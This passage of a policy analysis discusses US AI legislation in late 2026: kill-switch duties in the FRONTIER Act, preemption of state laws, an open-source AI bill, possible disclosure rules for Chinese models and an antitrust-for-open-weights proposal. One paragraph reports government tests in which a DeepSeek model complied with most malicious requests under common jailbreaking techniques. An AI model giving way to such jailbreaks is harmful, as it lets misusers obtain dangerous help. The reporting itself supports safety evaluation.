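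The bill leaves much to the department, which must update the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available. Its updates could explicitly exempt downloads or impose a duty that no open developer could meet. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the duty to copies that a company operates, as SB 1047's sponsors eventually did. Openness advocates would then have little to object to, but safety advocates would have no switch for the case that worries them most. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill also would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies have not offered to others.

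### Congress and the states in December 2026

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November.

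The main obstacle is whether federal law should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, a clause aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan is now reworking the bill into a federal minimum that would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Lieu also wants a federal minimum and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

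Open developers have more at stake in this argument than closed ones. A company can withhold a hosted service from one state, at least roughly, but people in California can download weights published for Texas, so the strictest state would in practice set the rule for the whole country. That gives openness advocates a reason to want one national standard, and safety advocates a reason to keep the states free to pass their own laws while Congress does nothing. Democrats are about to control six more state governments, so the states may well act first.

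Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, and it passed a House subcommittee five days later. It would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to the use of American open models, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries, covering censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse, and help with biological and other weapons.

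Evans's office describes comparing these models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but does not mention safeguards. A safety advocate could support the bill if it assessed both groups of models on the same terms, and an openness advocate would lose nothing, since the assessments don't block any release. Without that change, an American open model that refused no requests could benefit from a federal programme meant partly to warn people about such models.

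### The White House and Chinese models

The administration has threatened Chinese open models more than it has restricted them. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distilling American models. In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Two Republican committee chairs are investigating Airbnb and other users of Chinese models.

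Nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to ban these models, Ofonagoro reports in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A disclosure rule would do little damage to research or competition because the weights would stay available. It would also do little for safety because it sorts models by country of origin instead of by danger. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But the Manhattan Institute notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack its agents at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The developer's choices seem to matter more here than whether it publishes weights, and a "Chinese" label would not help a hospital identify a poorly safeguarded American model.

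### Antitrust relief in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's proposal is the most direct attempt to give each camp something it wants in a single law. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust lawsuits so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Under the proposal, Congress would grant that protection in return for scheduled, independently evaluated releases of weights. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional.

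Safety advocates would get cooperation between competitors and a test before each release, while openness advocates would get weights from companies that now publish few or none. Openness advocates have reason to hesitate, because Max von Thun's worry about a "safety cartel" applies to a law that lets the largest companies cooperate, and because a company could meet its schedule with models too weak to compete. Safety advocates might fear that a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. A workable version would therefore let a company miss a date without losing its protection if an independent evaluator had failed the model.

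The companies may be harder to persuade than either camp. They keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and publishing weights would give rivals much better access than an API does. The institute is asking them to accept more of the copying they want help preventing. It admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' business. If the capability lag keeps shrinking, that range will probably shrink too, because a model would have to be closer to the frontier to compete and would be more likely to fail the evaluation.
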